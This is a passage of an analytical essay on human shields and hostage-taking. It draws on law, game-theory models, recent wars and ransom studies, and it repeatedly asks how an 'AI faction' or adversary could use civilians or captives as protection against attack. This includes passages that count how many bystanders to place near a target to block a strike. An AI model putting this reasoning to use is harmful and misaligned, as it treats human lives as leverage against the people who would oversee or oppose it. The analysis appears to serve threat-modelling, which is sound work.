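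The Pentagon revised the manual in December 2016. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields* reports that attackers must now take feasible precautions to reduce the risk to shields and consider them when judging whether an attack is proportionate. The side using the shields still "assumes responsibility for their injury", though an attacker who neglects precautions may share it. *No Good Options Against ISIS Barbarism* argues that this division of responsibility is beyond reasonable dispute.

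Haque welcomed most of the change in *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense's Law of War Manual*, but found that the manual still let attackers give less weight to harm to voluntary shields, because they could consider the defender's responsibility for that harm when judging whether it was excessive. Haque also complained that the manual contained no presumption that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. The Pentagon added one in July 2023, as Voss (2023) explains in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*.

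The manual's passages on shields appear to remain in effect, but the people and offices that apply them have changed. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams and other mechanisms meant to limit civilian harm. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the United States also stayed away from a September 2026 meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians in combat, part of an effort it had co-founded. An adversary trying to judge how much the United States minds civilian deaths would probably learn more from these decisions than from the manual.

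Under the British manual, attackers must still take precautions, but the enemy's unlawful conduct "may be taken into account" in judging whether the harm was proportionate. Lawyers often cite this to support partly discounting harm to shields. Haque thinks the wording may be meant for a court judging a past attack, since it closely follows a passage about tribunals by the manual's general editor, A. P. V. Rogers. A court might reasonably acquit a commander in a doubtful case without advising future commanders to attack in similar cases.

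Israel's Supreme Court held in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings that people forced to act as shields are victims and keep their protection as civilians, while people who volunteer take a direct part in hostilities. Critics doubt that the government has kept to the accepted law. In *Israel's Rewriting of the Law of War*, Rubenstein (2023) argues that the government's statements on proportionality and civilian harm rewrite that law. This is an opponent's reading of wartime statements, so it is weak evidence of how much, if at all, Israeli commanders discount harm to shields.

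The Red Cross would give voluntary shields more protection than the Israeli court did. It holds that they take a direct part in hostilities only if they physically obstruct an attack, for instance by blocking a road, and not if they merely make it legally or morally awkward. Stéphanie Bouchié de Belle, a Red Cross officer, goes further in *Chained to cannons or wearing targets on their T-shirts*, arguing that shields remain civilians even when they volunteer. Schmitt sides with the Israeli court on volunteers, but would treat anyone whose motives are in doubt as forced.

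The moral case for giving less weight to harm to human shields is partly that it is unfair for an enemy to gain an advantage by breaking the law over an army that obeys it. Supporters also argue that the side that put people in danger is responsible for what happens to them, and that voluntary shields chose to take the risk.

Haque replies that the shielder's guilt does not reduce the attacker's, because the shielder is to blame for placing the people there and the attacker for choosing to kill them. Proportionality also compares only the harm to civilians with the military advantage, and the enemy's crime does not change how much either counts. On volunteer shields, Haque cites Janina Dill's point that attackers often can't tell whether someone is near a target by choice, let alone to protect it.

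I think Haque has the stronger argument. The fairness argument gives a good reason to punish the shielder, but a discount penalizes the shields instead. The remaining disagreement over volunteers matters less than the amount written about it suggests, because seven of the roughly 3.4 million people in Gordon and Perugini's count were volunteers. A discount that applied only to them would barely affect an adversary's plans.

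### What a discount would do to the incentive

Applying the discount to everyone would matter much more, and Artz makes a humane argument for it. Fighters keep using shields because armies sometimes hold their fire, much as a gambler keeps playing a slot machine because it sometimes pays out. Artz therefore argues that armies should never let shields keep them from a military objective, so that the tactic stops working and more civilians live in the long run.

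With full information, Humphreys's model supports part of this. If the state halves the weight it gives to civilian deaths, from 0.3 to 0.15, the share of fighters who hide falls from 60% to 30%, and still nobody dies. But this requires the rebels to know about the lower weight and believe the state will act on it. If they go on hiding 60% of their fighters, the state attacks, because it now gains 0.3 and loses only 0.15. The rebels then learn of the change from an attack that kills the civilians present.

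Always attacking would also fail against rebels who want to draw fire. By Artz's account they gain from being attacked, and the machine would now attack every time. Where people merely live near the fighting, nobody placed them there, so discounting their lives may deter nobody and only make them easier to kill. Haque also objects on legal grounds that only a concrete and direct military advantage counts, which excludes the hope that fewer people will use shields in some later war.

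Humphreys plans to study what happens as states appear to face fewer penalties for killing civilians. Both the state's own concern, θ, and the penalties that law and policy add, π, would count against an attack. Humphreys conjectures that a lower π would mean less hiding and no violence when everyone is fully informed, but more violence when they aren't. A lower π might also give states more reason to show what they care about, because their restraint would be harder to attribute to fear of penalties.

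A legal discount lowers π but does not change θ. Suppose a caring faction has θ = 0.2 and π = 0.1, so that 60% of its enemy's fighters can hide when k is 0.5. If it abolished every legal penalty, 40% could still hide, because the faction would still not want to kill the people around them. To reduce the figure to zero, the faction would have to carry out attacks it believes do more harm than good, and its enemy would have to expect it to.

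## What recent wars show about human shields

Humphreys's model implies that human shields protect minor targets better than vital ones, and that shields die when somebody misjudges how much the attacker cares about them. Wars since 1990 broadly support both points, but they also include behaviour that fits the model less well. Some fighters hide civilians in the hope that bombs will kill them, and some attackers call people shields mainly to excuse having killed them.

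The main cases differ in who the shields were and in whether the attacker could afford to wait:

| Case | People used | What they shielded | Did the attacker hold back? | Deaths | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1990–91 | Foreign civilians, prisoners of war | Dams, refineries, factories | No, but the foreign civilians had left by then | None of the freed foreigners | Iraq |
| Bosnia, 1995 | UN peacekeepers and observers | Bosnian Serb military sites | Largely, for three months | None in NATO strikes | Bosnian Serb leaders |
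| Mosul, 2016–17 | Residents | Islamic State fighters | It kept attacking | At least 426 civilians in 45 attacks | Both sides |
| Gaza since 2023, Hamas | Residents and, by Israel's account, hostages | Fighters, weapons, tunnels | Israel reportedly loosened its limits | No separate count of shields | Disputed |
| Gaza since 2023, Israeli troops | Palestinian civilians | Soldiers searching buildings | Unknown | No reliable count | Israeli army |

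### Foreign captives in Iraq and Bosnia

In *Human shields in contemporary conflicts*, Douillard (2021) recounts how Saddam Hussein tried to protect Iraq's strategic sites during the crisis over Kuwait. He said he was willing to use "nationals from aggressive nations" as shields, and his government placed foreign hostages at dams, refineries and factories. It released the foreign civilians in December 1990, about six weeks before the American-led coalition started bombing, so we can't tell from the war how much protection they would have given. Iraq also placed prisoners of war at such sites, and the air campaign went ahead.

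The Bosnian Serbs gained more from their captives. In May 1995 NATO bombed ammunition depots near their headquarters at Pale. In response, Serb forces seized nearly 400 United Nations peacekeepers and observers and chained some of them to likely targets. NATO largely stopped bombing, and the Serbs released the captives over the following weeks. By late August the UN had moved its troops out of the Serbs' reach, and NATO began a much larger air campaign. The Yugoslavia tribunal later convicted the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić of hostage-taking.

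These captives were an unusually strong deterrent because many came from the countries that would have done the bombing, they were shown on television around the world, and an attack on an ammunition depot could be delayed. The protection depended entirely on holding them, so it ended once the UN had pulled its people back.

Attackers have held back for local civilians too, when the stakes were moderate. Kinsella (2017), in *Gender and Human Shielding*, quotes the Afghan general Mohaidin Ghori, who said in 2010 that Taliban fighters had put women and children on rooftops and fired from behind them. His troops had to hold their fire or advance much more slowly. In August 2016 fighters from Islamic State, the jihadist group that then ruled parts of Iraq and Syria, took about 2,000 civilians with them as they retreated from the Syrian town of Manbij. A spokesman for the American-led coalition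 said it had watched the convoy without shooting because it had to treat everyone in it as a non-combatant. Holding back delayed Ghori's troops and let some Islamic State fighters escape from a town the group had already lost.

### Shields and bait in Mosul

In October 2016, Iraqi forces and the coalition set out to retake Mosul, the largest city Islamic State held. According to Informed Comment (2016), the UN human rights office reported that month that the group had abducted at least 5,370 families from one sub-district and was reportedly moving them to places where its fighters were. In the west of the city, fighters welded people's doors shut and booby-trapped the exits. Amnesty International's *At Any Cost* (2017) describes how they also drove thousands of villagers into the combat zone. They killed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people who tried to flee, and hanged bodies in public.

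Attacks continued despite the use of human shields. TheJournal.ie's *'ISIS welded our doors shut and rigged them with bombs'* reports that Amnesty interviewed 151 residents, experts and analysts and documented 45 attacks between January and mid-May 2017, which killed at least 426 civilians. In the worst, on 17 March, an air strike aimed at two snipers killed at least 105 people. The American military's investigation concluded that the planners hadn't known civilians were in the building and that explosives placed there by Islamic State had brought it down.

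If that account is right, the people in the building could not have deterred the strike, because shields restrain only an attacker who knows about them. Islamic State seems to have exploited this. In The World's *ISIS has found a new, deadly use for human shields in Mosul* (2017), the American colonel Joe Scrocca accuses the group of moving civilians into buildings without the coalition's knowledge and then opening fire to invite an air strike. Scrocca was speaking for the side that dropped the bombs, and his account shifted the blame away from it, but it fits the pattern of drawing fire that Humphreys describes.

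Ground troops had options that pilots lacked, such as going round human shields instead of shooting through them. Outside Mosul, Islamic State fighters were marching a column of families towards the city, and some of the men in it believed they were to be shields. Iraqi police in armoured vehicles drove round the side of the column, the fighters ran, and the police took the families to a town outside the combat zone. Amnesty International reported during the battle that, in the air strikes it investigated, survivors often recalled fighters on the roof or in the garden, but the bombs destroyed the entire house.

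The UN's human rights chief, Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, called Islamic State's use of shields "cowardly and disgraceful", but he also urged the coalition to reconsider its tactics to avoid falling into a "trap". By then, the UN had verified the deaths of at least 307 people in under five weeks, according to the Church Times.

### Provoking attacks to bring in outsiders

The political scientist Alan Kuperman argues in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008) that Bosnian Muslim leaders in 1992 and the Kosovo Liberation Army in the late 1990s challenged far stronger Serb forces partly because they expected retaliation against their own civilians to prompt Western intervention. "Moral hazard" is an insurance term for the way protection against a loss encourages people to risk it. Kuperman's best evidence is rebel leaders' own accounts of their reasoning. The strategy arguably worked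 in Kosovo, since NATO bombed Serbia in 1999.

Jon Western, another political scientist, replied that Bosnia's leaders had good reason to fear staying in a Yugoslavia run by Slobodan Milošević, whether or not anyone would rescue them. In *On the Limits of Moral Hazard* (2012), Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams objected that if the theory were right, rebellions and massacres should have become more common as intervention did, and they saw no such trend. Kuperman's theory probably explains Kosovo better than civil wars in general. Even there, rebels can know their actions will get civilians killed without fighting for that reason.

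If Kuperman is right, even if only about Kosovo, concern about civilians can be exploited in another way. The rebels relied on NATO's concern for Albanian villagers, so they didn't need Serbia to care about them. A faction that values human life could be drawn into a war by the same concern that would make it hold its fire as an attacker.

### The evidence from Gaza

The accusation of shielding has mattered more in Gaza than in any other recent war. Hamas, the Islamist group that ran the territory, led the 7 October 2023 attack on Israel, which killed about 1,200 people. Israel's campaign in response had killed more than 45,000 people by December 2024, according to Gaza's health ministry. Israeli leaders say destruction on this scale was unavoidable because Hamas hides among civilians.

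There is good evidence that Hamas places military assets among civilians. War on the Rocks' *Lessons From Gaza's Most Vulnerable* lists military facilities beneath schools and hospitals and human shields on the roofs of homes. Israel also says Hamas leaders kept captured Israelis near them for protection. Hamas denies using human shields. A paper from the Middle East Institute accepts that fighters and weapons have been found in or near civilian buildings, in violation of international law, but says it is unclear whether Hamas put them there to deter attack. Some 2.3 million people lived in Gaza's less than 140 square miles, so there were few places to put military assets away from civilians.

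Building under a hospital takes planning, so it is better evidence of intent to use human shields than a fighter sleeping at home. But a tunnel hides people and protects them from bombs even under an empty field. Whatever Hamas intended, Israel had to decide how many bystanders it was willing to kill to reach the people below.

Israeli soldiers have also used Palestinians as shields. For years the army used a "neighbour procedure" in which soldiers made a civilian go and persuade a wanted person to come out. The defence ministry defended it, but Israel's Supreme Court banned it in 2005. According to the encyclopedia article *Human shields in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, soldiers have also forced Palestinians to remove suspicious objects and to walk through buildings that might contain booby traps. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz found that troops in the latest war had widely used Palestinians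 dressed in Israeli uniforms as shields. The military says that its orders forbid the practice and that it investigates reported cases.

This use of civilians only partly depends on the enemy's concern for them. A gunman who recognises a Palestinian in the doorway may hesitate, though he is less likely to recognise one in Israeli uniform. A tripwire goes off whoever touches it, so a civilian walking ahead protects the soldiers by dying first. An adversary indifferent to human life could therefore use people this way against an equally indifferent enemy.

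### The accusation as an excuse

Gordon and Perugini worry about how easily the label "human shields" spreads, and describe it as a "kind of pre-emptive legal defence". It lets an attacker blame the deaths on the enemy, or even on the dead if the attacker decides they chose to stay. Kinsella notes that during a war, only the attacker is in a position to judge the intentions of the people who stayed. Douillard adds that the label can make a higher death toll seem acceptable even though nothing about the people has changed.

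Another Middle East Institute analysis found that American politicians including Joe Biden, Marco Rubio and Bernie Sanders had repeated the claim that Hamas uses human shields. *Shielding Genocide?*, an article from the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, counts more than 900 Israeli attacks on medical facilities in Gaza since October 2023 and disputes the use of shielding claims to justify such attacks.

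Defenders of Israel's position reply that restraint encourages shielding, so the blame should fall on whoever fights from among civilians. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs points out that Western armies have killed many civilians in similar conditions. It cites the 1993 battle in Mogadishu, in which women and children served as shields, 18 American soldiers died, and American fire is believed to have killed over a thousand civilians.

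That precedent shows how common such killing is, but it doesn't make the killing acceptable. Gordon and Perugini are right that a true accusation of shielding doesn't settle whether a particular strike was worth the deaths. But they don't show that the accusation is usually false, and in Mosul it was plainly true. Another article in War on the Rocks makes what seems the better point about Gaza, that an attacker has more reason to be careful if civilians can't escape the fighting.

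### The attackers' own limits

Some armies have set a number for how many civilians they will risk killing. The US military called its number the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* explains it as the number of civilian casualties an operation could cause before it needed approval from higher up. With that approval, a strike expected to exceed the number could still go ahead.

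Early in the Iraq war, strikes expected to kill many civilians needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. In a question to the Pentagon printed by Common Dreams (2009), Senator John Kerry cited a New York Times report that Rumsfeld had personally approved over 50 strikes, each expected to kill up to 50 civilians. Kerry gave the threshold for Rumsfeld's approval as 50 deaths, though other accounts put it at about 30. The Pentagon deleted its answer about whether the policy still applied in Afghanistan.

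By 2017 the civilian-casualty cutoff for Afghanistan was zero because civilian deaths were damaging relations with the Afghan government, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017). The cutoff in the war against Islamic State also started at zero, but the Pentagon had loosened it by April 2016 as it stepped up the campaign to retake cities and kill the group's leaders (Military Times, 2016). According to the opinion article, the Pentagon did this because it thought Islamic State was the greater threat. The same military was therefore applying different limits in different wars under the same law.

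A Pentagon review found temporary increases in civilian casualties between 2015 and 2017 but concluded that giving lower-ranking commanders more authority to strike was not a major cause, The Cipher Brief reports. Some of the increase may have come from fighting in a crowded city. The Pentagon dropped the numerical cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily.

Israel reportedly loosened its limits much faster. A New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that the military changed its rules within hours of the October 2023 attack. The main finding, as summarised in Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, was that mid-ranking officers could now order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The earlier limit was between zero and five, according to Israel Hayom (2024). The new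 order let the military hit ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours instead of waiting until they were alone outside. The military also removed a daily cap on the total number of civilians put at risk, and its high command approved a few strikes that it knew might kill as many as 100, as Country News reports.

One strike in late October 2023 killed the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari and, the monitoring group Airwars estimates, at least 125 other people. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* says that a newspaper used the group's record of 136 strikes, each of which killed at least 15 people, to show the effect of the looser rules. The Israeli military denies the allegations, according to Ynet.

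The investigation also found that the military had run out of vetted targets and turned to a new AI system to find more. To estimate how many civilians were present, the military relied on statistical models of mobile phone use instead of the detailed surveillance used in earlier campaigns. If such a model counts too few people, the attacker will strike even when its own limit on civilian harm should rule the strike out. Human shields in an area without phone service could go uncounted, like the hidden civilians in Mosul.

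The changes in these limits suggest that θ, the weight an attacker puts on civilian deaths, can change. It may fall when people are angry or frightened, and even a constant θ gives less protection as the target becomes more valuable. Either way, the side using shields is likely to lose their protection just as it becomes dangerous enough to need it. An AI faction therefore cannot rely on fifty thousand residents to protect it as well in the last week of a war as in the first.

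Higher limits don't necessarily open up more targets, though. If an adversary knows that an officer must ask for permission when more than five bystanders are at risk, it can keep six nearby. If the limit is 20, it needs 21, which is easy to arrange in a city and puts 15 more people in danger. Raising the limits probably worked best against fighters who were at home and hadn't arranged any shielding.

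### What surveys and experiments have found

Public opinion helps determine what a democratic attacker will do. Dill and Schubiger (2021), in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, surveyed 3,000 American adults about an invented war. Each respondent saw five pairs of possible attacks with randomly varied features and chose one from each pair. Respondents were 31 percentage points less likely to choose an attack expected to kill 2,000 civilians than one expected to kill almost nobody. They were only 20 points more likely to choose an attack that was crucial to victory than one that contributed insignificantly.

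Respondents cared far more about their own soldiers than about foreign civilians. When they chose between whole strategies for the war, three million foreign civilian casualties and 20,000 American military casualties each reduced support by roughly 20 points. This may help explain why Iraq and the Bosnian Serbs seized foreigners even though they had plenty of local people available.

Dill and Schubiger also varied how much the endangered civilians helped the enemy's war effort. Even work in a munitions factory did not change which attack people chose. If the same holds for volunteer shields, the public may discount their lives less than some lawyers would.

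Experts who apply the rule of proportionality disagree widely about what it permits. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 ordinary Americans. Respondents considered two scenarios, one targeting a small airbase and the other the enemy's main headquarters. They could allow no civilian deaths, allow any number, give a maximum, or decline to answer. Officers and academics did allow more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, as the rule requires.

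*Proportionality in Public Policy*, a collection of research summaries, reports that among respondents who gave a maximum number of deaths they would accept for the headquarters, the median was 125 for academics and 50 for officers. The middle half of the academics' answers spanned 450 deaths, and the officers' spanned 183. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* notes that Israeli officers accepted fewer deaths than American officers, but the researchers collected these answers years before the war in Gaza.

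Political views also affect these judgments. The same collection describes an experiment by Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mordechai Kremnitzer and Sharon Alon, who asked 331 lawyers and legal academics to judge a plan for a targeted killing. The average probability of calling it proportionate was 91% among hawks and 52% among doves. Whether a hundred human shields protect an adversary therefore depends on which officer reviews the attack. Fifty thousand look like more reliable protection, since that is a thousand times the officers' median for a headquarters.

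A writer in Just Security warns against reading too much into surveys about proportionality. The legal test is whether a commander's judgment was reasonable given what the commander knew, and respondents who see only a casualty figure and a short description of the target know much less. This is a good reason not to use the survey results as a legal standard. It matters less for predicting restraint, because real commanders also have to turn a vague rule into a decision.

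Public support for a strike depends heavily on what people know about the bystanders. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don’t know can hurt you*, asked 464 Americans whether a pilot should bomb a farmhouse containing an Islamic State chemical weapons maker and one other person. 24% said yes when the other person was an innocent civilian, 78% when he was another Islamic State soldier, and 59% when nobody knew who he was. Respondents also thought the unidentified person deserved to die more than any of the bystanders described as non-combatants, including one who profited from the war. A repeat in 2020 with 271 people gave similar results. Shields evidently need to be recognisable as civilians, and an attacker who wants public support has a reason not to find out who they are.

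The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Public Opinion on Civilian Casualties in the War on Terror* describes the experiment closest to actual shielding, by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino. In the scenario, 20 Taliban leaders were meeting in a building with 40 civilians who knew nothing about the meeting. Given a choice between killing everyone and letting the leaders go, 66% of Americans approved the strike.

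*Civilian casualties and public support for military action* reports four survey experiments that Robert Johns and Graeme Davies ran in the United States and Britain. According to the Peace Science Digest, more civilian deaths reduced support for military action, but mentioning "women and children", a cue people usually associate with shields, did not. In six experiments by Roblin, which Inkstick describes, support was lower when civilian deaths were foreseeable than when they were accidental, and lowest when they were intentional. An attacker who knows that shields are present can foresee their deaths, so it would rather the public thought of them as accidents.

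None of these experiments compared civilians whom the enemy had deliberately placed at a target with civilians who were there anyway. They show that numbers, identity and the attacker's intent affect support for a strike, but they don't measure how much of the blame shifts to the enemy when an attacker says "human shields". Gordon and Perugini's argument depends on that shift.

### Strikes that never happened

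A recent case from Iran shows how hard it is to tell whether shields have worked. Donald Trump threatened to bomb the country's power plants unless it reopened the Strait of Hormuz by the evening of 7 April 2026. That day, an Iranian official asked young people, athletes, artists, students and professors to form human chains around the plants at 2 p.m. (Fortune, 2026). The appeal extended to children (Vilches Arguello, *Iran Calls on Children, Civilians to Form Human Shields Around Power Plants*, 2026). Officials claimed that more than 14 million people had joined, but the first photographs showed dozens at each site (Vanguard, *Iranians form human chains at power plants after Trump’s threat*, 2026).

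Some people objected to the term "human shields" here. An expert quoted by Common Dreams (2026) thought the real question was why anyone was targeting civilian infrastructure. The laws of war already forbid attacking a plant that supplies only homes, so the people around it are protecting something the attacker has no right to hit.

Even an undamaged power plant would be weak evidence that the human chains had worked, because diplomacy or the plant's military value could also explain why it wasn't struck. Trump had already postponed strikes on Iran's energy infrastructure by five days in March because of talks. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026) criticised that decision, arguing that the duty to spare civilians shouldn't depend on negotiations. The United States and Israel had not been sparing infrastructure in general. A photograph in Rediff's *Iran asks citizens to form 'human chains'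 around power plants* (2026) shows a bridge in Karaj that a strike had damaged by 3 April.

The same problem affects the whole record, because counts of dead shields don't show how often shields prevented an attack. Suppose one attacker considers a hundred shielded targets, spares 90 and bombs ten, while another considers ten and bombs them all. The shields protected 90% of the targets in the first war and none in the second. But journalists and investigators will find ten bombed sites in each war, with bodies in the rubble, and the shields will seem to have failed every time.

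The known cases of restraint, such as Ghori's slow advance and the convoy from Manbij, were reported by the side that held its fire, and an army has an obvious interest in being seen to spare civilians. The adversary usually has no interest in admitting that it hid behind civilians. Douillard notes that there has been very little research on human shields apart from legal work, and nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of how often shields prevent an attack.

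A military that estimates civilian deaths before planned strikes could compile a record of the strikes it called off, and an AI system that helped choose the targets could log every one it rejected and why. But the military would have good reason to keep that log secret, because the enemy could use it to work out how many people to put around a target to prevent a strike.

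## Hostage-taking and the price of concessions

Hostage-taking is better documented than shielding because the captor has to make a demand and somebody has to answer it. Researchers can count abductions, compare countries that pay ransoms with those that refuse, and see which hostages come home, but they still disagree about whether refusing to pay protects anyone.

### Selten's kidnapping game

The economist Reinhard Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, reduced the bargaining to a few moves. A kidnapper demands a ransom D, and the hostage's family offers C, which may be less than D. The kidnapper then either takes the money and frees the hostage or kills him. Selten assumes that a low offer may provoke the kidnapper into killing against his own interest, with probability

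a × (1 − C/D)

where a is the chance that he kills if the family offers nothing. The family would give up W to prevent the death. The police catch the kidnapper with probability q, and if he has freed the hostage by then, the family gets its ransom back.

Selten had to treat killing the hostage as irrational because a calculating kidnapper would never do it. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) compares the kidnapper's payoffs. If he frees the hostage, he keeps the ransom if he escapes and is punished if he doesn't. If he kills the hostage, he gets no ransom, is worse off even if he escapes, and faces a punishment at least as bad if he is caught. Freeing the hostage is therefore better for him even when the family offers nothing. A family that knew its kidnapper was perfectly calculating could refuse to pay and still get the hostage back, so nobody would have a reason to kidnap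 for ransom.

An indifferent adversary has no more reason to kill than this kidnapper does. If it expects the same punishment either way and the other side offers nothing, it is equally well off killing or releasing the hostage. Any offer above zero makes release the better choice. The adversary's leverage in this game comes from the other side's doubt about what it will do if its demands aren't met.

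The kidnapper does best by demanding the largest sum that the family will pay in full, which is

D = [a/(1 + a)] × W/(1 − q)

Suppose the family would give up 100 units to save the hostage, the kidnapper has a one-in-four chance of killing if offered nothing, and the police never catch him. His best demand is 20 units. Asking for more backfires:

| Demand | Family's best offer | Chance that he kills | Ransom he can expect |
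|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 12.5% | 10.9 |
| 34 or more | 0 | 25% | 0 |

At 25 units the family would rather pay half and run some risk, and at 34 or more it would rather pay nothing and hope. Even a kidnapper who is almost certain to kill if unpaid can't get more than 50 of the family's 100 units.

Better policing can deter kidnapping even though it raises the ransom demand. If the police catch half of all kidnappers, the best demand doubles to 40, because the family expects to get its money back half the time. The kidnapper's expected ransom is still 20, but he now has an even chance of prison, so kidnapping stops being worthwhile if he minds prison more than losing 40 units. Iqbal and colleagues recommend putting extra effort into catching kidnappers who kill. That discourages kidnapping, and it also lowers the ransom if families find a murder easier to bear when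 the murderer is in prison. If a kidnapper is instead more likely to be caught after freeing the hostage than after killing him, killing can become the rational choice. This may happen regardless of police policy when a freed hostage could describe his captor's face.

### Why promises never to pay break down

Many governments try to prevent kidnapping by announcing that they will never pay. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) worked out when a government would want to make this commitment. In their model, the government first spends money on protection, which determines how likely an abduction is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to attempt one. If they believe the government will never concede, and concessions are all they want, they don't attempt an abduction, and the government loses nothing by making the promise.

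The government makes its promise before it knows who will be taken hostage. In *Terrorism & game theory*, Sandler and Arce (2003) explain that if terrorists capture someone important enough, refusing can harm the government more than conceding, and it will regret the promise. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent because it was the best one to announce but is no longer the best one to follow. Terrorists who foresee this have a reason to aim for valuable hostages. In May 1974, Israel was ready to trade prisoners for schoolchildren seized at Maalot, despite its firm policy of not negotiating.

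A government's promise never to concede will stop hostage-taking altogether only if terrorists believe it and the government knows beforehand what it would lose by refusing. The terrorists must also gain nothing from a failed negotiation, such as publicity or martyrdom, and protection must be good enough to make abductions fail. Sandler and Arce consider each of these conditions doubtful in practice. They suggest that only something like a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for conceding would make a government keep its promise.

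The United States broke its no-concessions policy in the 1980s, when it secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help in freeing Americans held in Lebanon. Brian Michael Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, recounts that as the captors released individual hostages, they took more, which gave them a "bank account" of hostages to trade. Jenkins, who began studying hostage-taking for the research organisation RAND in 1972, believes the American government shouldn't pay ransoms, but he has taken part in cases where private parties did. The policy has never stopped families and companies from paying, so a kidnapper who believes the government will concede nothing may still expect money from them.

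A faction that values human life would face the same conflict between protecting this hostage and protecting future ones. Suppose the enemy holds one of its people, who has a 40% chance of dying if the faction refuses to pay and a 10% chance if it pays. The faction expects five more abductions over the next year if it refuses now and eight if it pays. Each later hostage would face the same risks of death.

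| Policy | People taken, including the first | Expected deaths among them | Ransoms paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Pay now, refuse later | 9 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Always pay | 9 | 0.9 | 9 |

Paying makes the first hostage much safer but leads to three more people being taken captive. Paying "just this once" is the worst policy because it attracts the extra kidnappers and then leaves their victims with the higher risk that comes with refusal. Always paying ranks best only because the table omits what the enemy buys with the money. It saves 1.5 more lives than always refusing and costs nine ransoms. If every six ransoms fund attacks that kill one person, those nine lead to 1.5 deaths, which cancels the advantage.

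### Does refusing protect anyone?

In 2012 David Cohen, then the American official in charge of combating terrorist finance, said that hostage-takers seemed to prefer not to take Americans or Britons because they knew they would get no ransom. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) tested the idea in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They grouped countries by how often those countries made concessions, and fitted a statistical model of kidnapping counts that allowed the underlying rate to shift abruptly at unknown dates. Terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

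Captors' success with American hostages and with hostages from countries reputed to pay differed less than those countries' reputations suggest. According to Jenkins, between 2001 and 2013 captors obtained concessions in 23.8% of cases involving citizens of the ten countries reputed to pay and in 10.7% of cases involving Americans, though the American cases can include concessions by other governments. Before 2001, captors obtained concessions slightly more often in cases involving Americans than in those involving citizens of the ten countries.

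New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) counted 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001, and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken. The United States had the most hostages, with 225, followed by Italy with 148, France with 143 and Britain with 137. The United States and Britain refuse to pay ransoms, while Italy and France are widely believed to pay them. Hostages from the two countries that refuse to pay were freed less often, however. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33% of the Britons and 25% of the Americans.

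Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton agreed on both points in an earlier study for the military academy at West Point. They found that jihadist groups executed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Westerners. Jenkins cautions that these groups also hated the United States more than most countries, which could explain part of the gap. But jihadists disliked France too, and yet released many more of its citizens. In 2010, France began paying ransoms less often and attempting more rescues, and its hostages fared worse. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's records came after that change, although the French government never stopped paying entirely.

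The studies conflict mainly over who gets kidnapped. Raw counts can't settle this, because there may be more Americans than Italians within a kidnapper's reach. Brandt and colleagues avoid part of that problem by following each group of countries over time, but a rise in European kidnappings could still reflect where kidnappers were operating as well as who had paid them. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda's branch in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans, carried out many of the kidnappings after 2001.

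Kidnappers often take whoever is at hand. Criminal gangs in some countries seize anyone they can and sell the captives to terrorists, who may learn the hostage's nationality only then. If so, a French ransom encourages people to hunt for foreigners of any nationality, and some of those they catch will be American. Ransoms could then increase kidnapping everywhere without making citizens of the paying countries more likely targets than others, which would reconcile much of the evidence. If a government refused to pay, the hostages who died as a result would be its own citizens, while every country would share the benefit of fewer kidnappings.

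Jenkins finds stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusing them deters it. Brazil released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador after his abduction that December. In Argentina the government refused to pay, so urban guerrillas turned to companies, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused concessions. They declined in all three countries once the authorities had crushed the groups responsible, often brutally, even in Brazil, where the guerrillas had won every negotiation.

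Recent events in West Africa suggest how much a single concession can strengthen an armed group. United Nations experts reported in August 2026 that a ransom of about $50 million, paid in late 2025, had helped al-Qaeda-linked militants advance from Mali across the region, according to *A $50 million hostage ransom funded al Qaeda's Mali offensive, UN says* (Lewis, 2026). The UN report didn't name the payer, but regional sources cited in *UN Links UAE Ransom to Sahel Militant Expansion* (Africanews, 2026) say the United Arab Emirates paid it to free one of its citizens and two other foreigners. Most of the money went to a group with an estimated 7,000 to 8,000 fighters, which reportedly spent it on weapons, supplies and recruits. The full ransom was equal to more than $6,000 per fighter. A ransom that large could easily lead to more deaths than it prevented, and a study of hostages wouldn't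 count those deaths.

### Israel's exchanges

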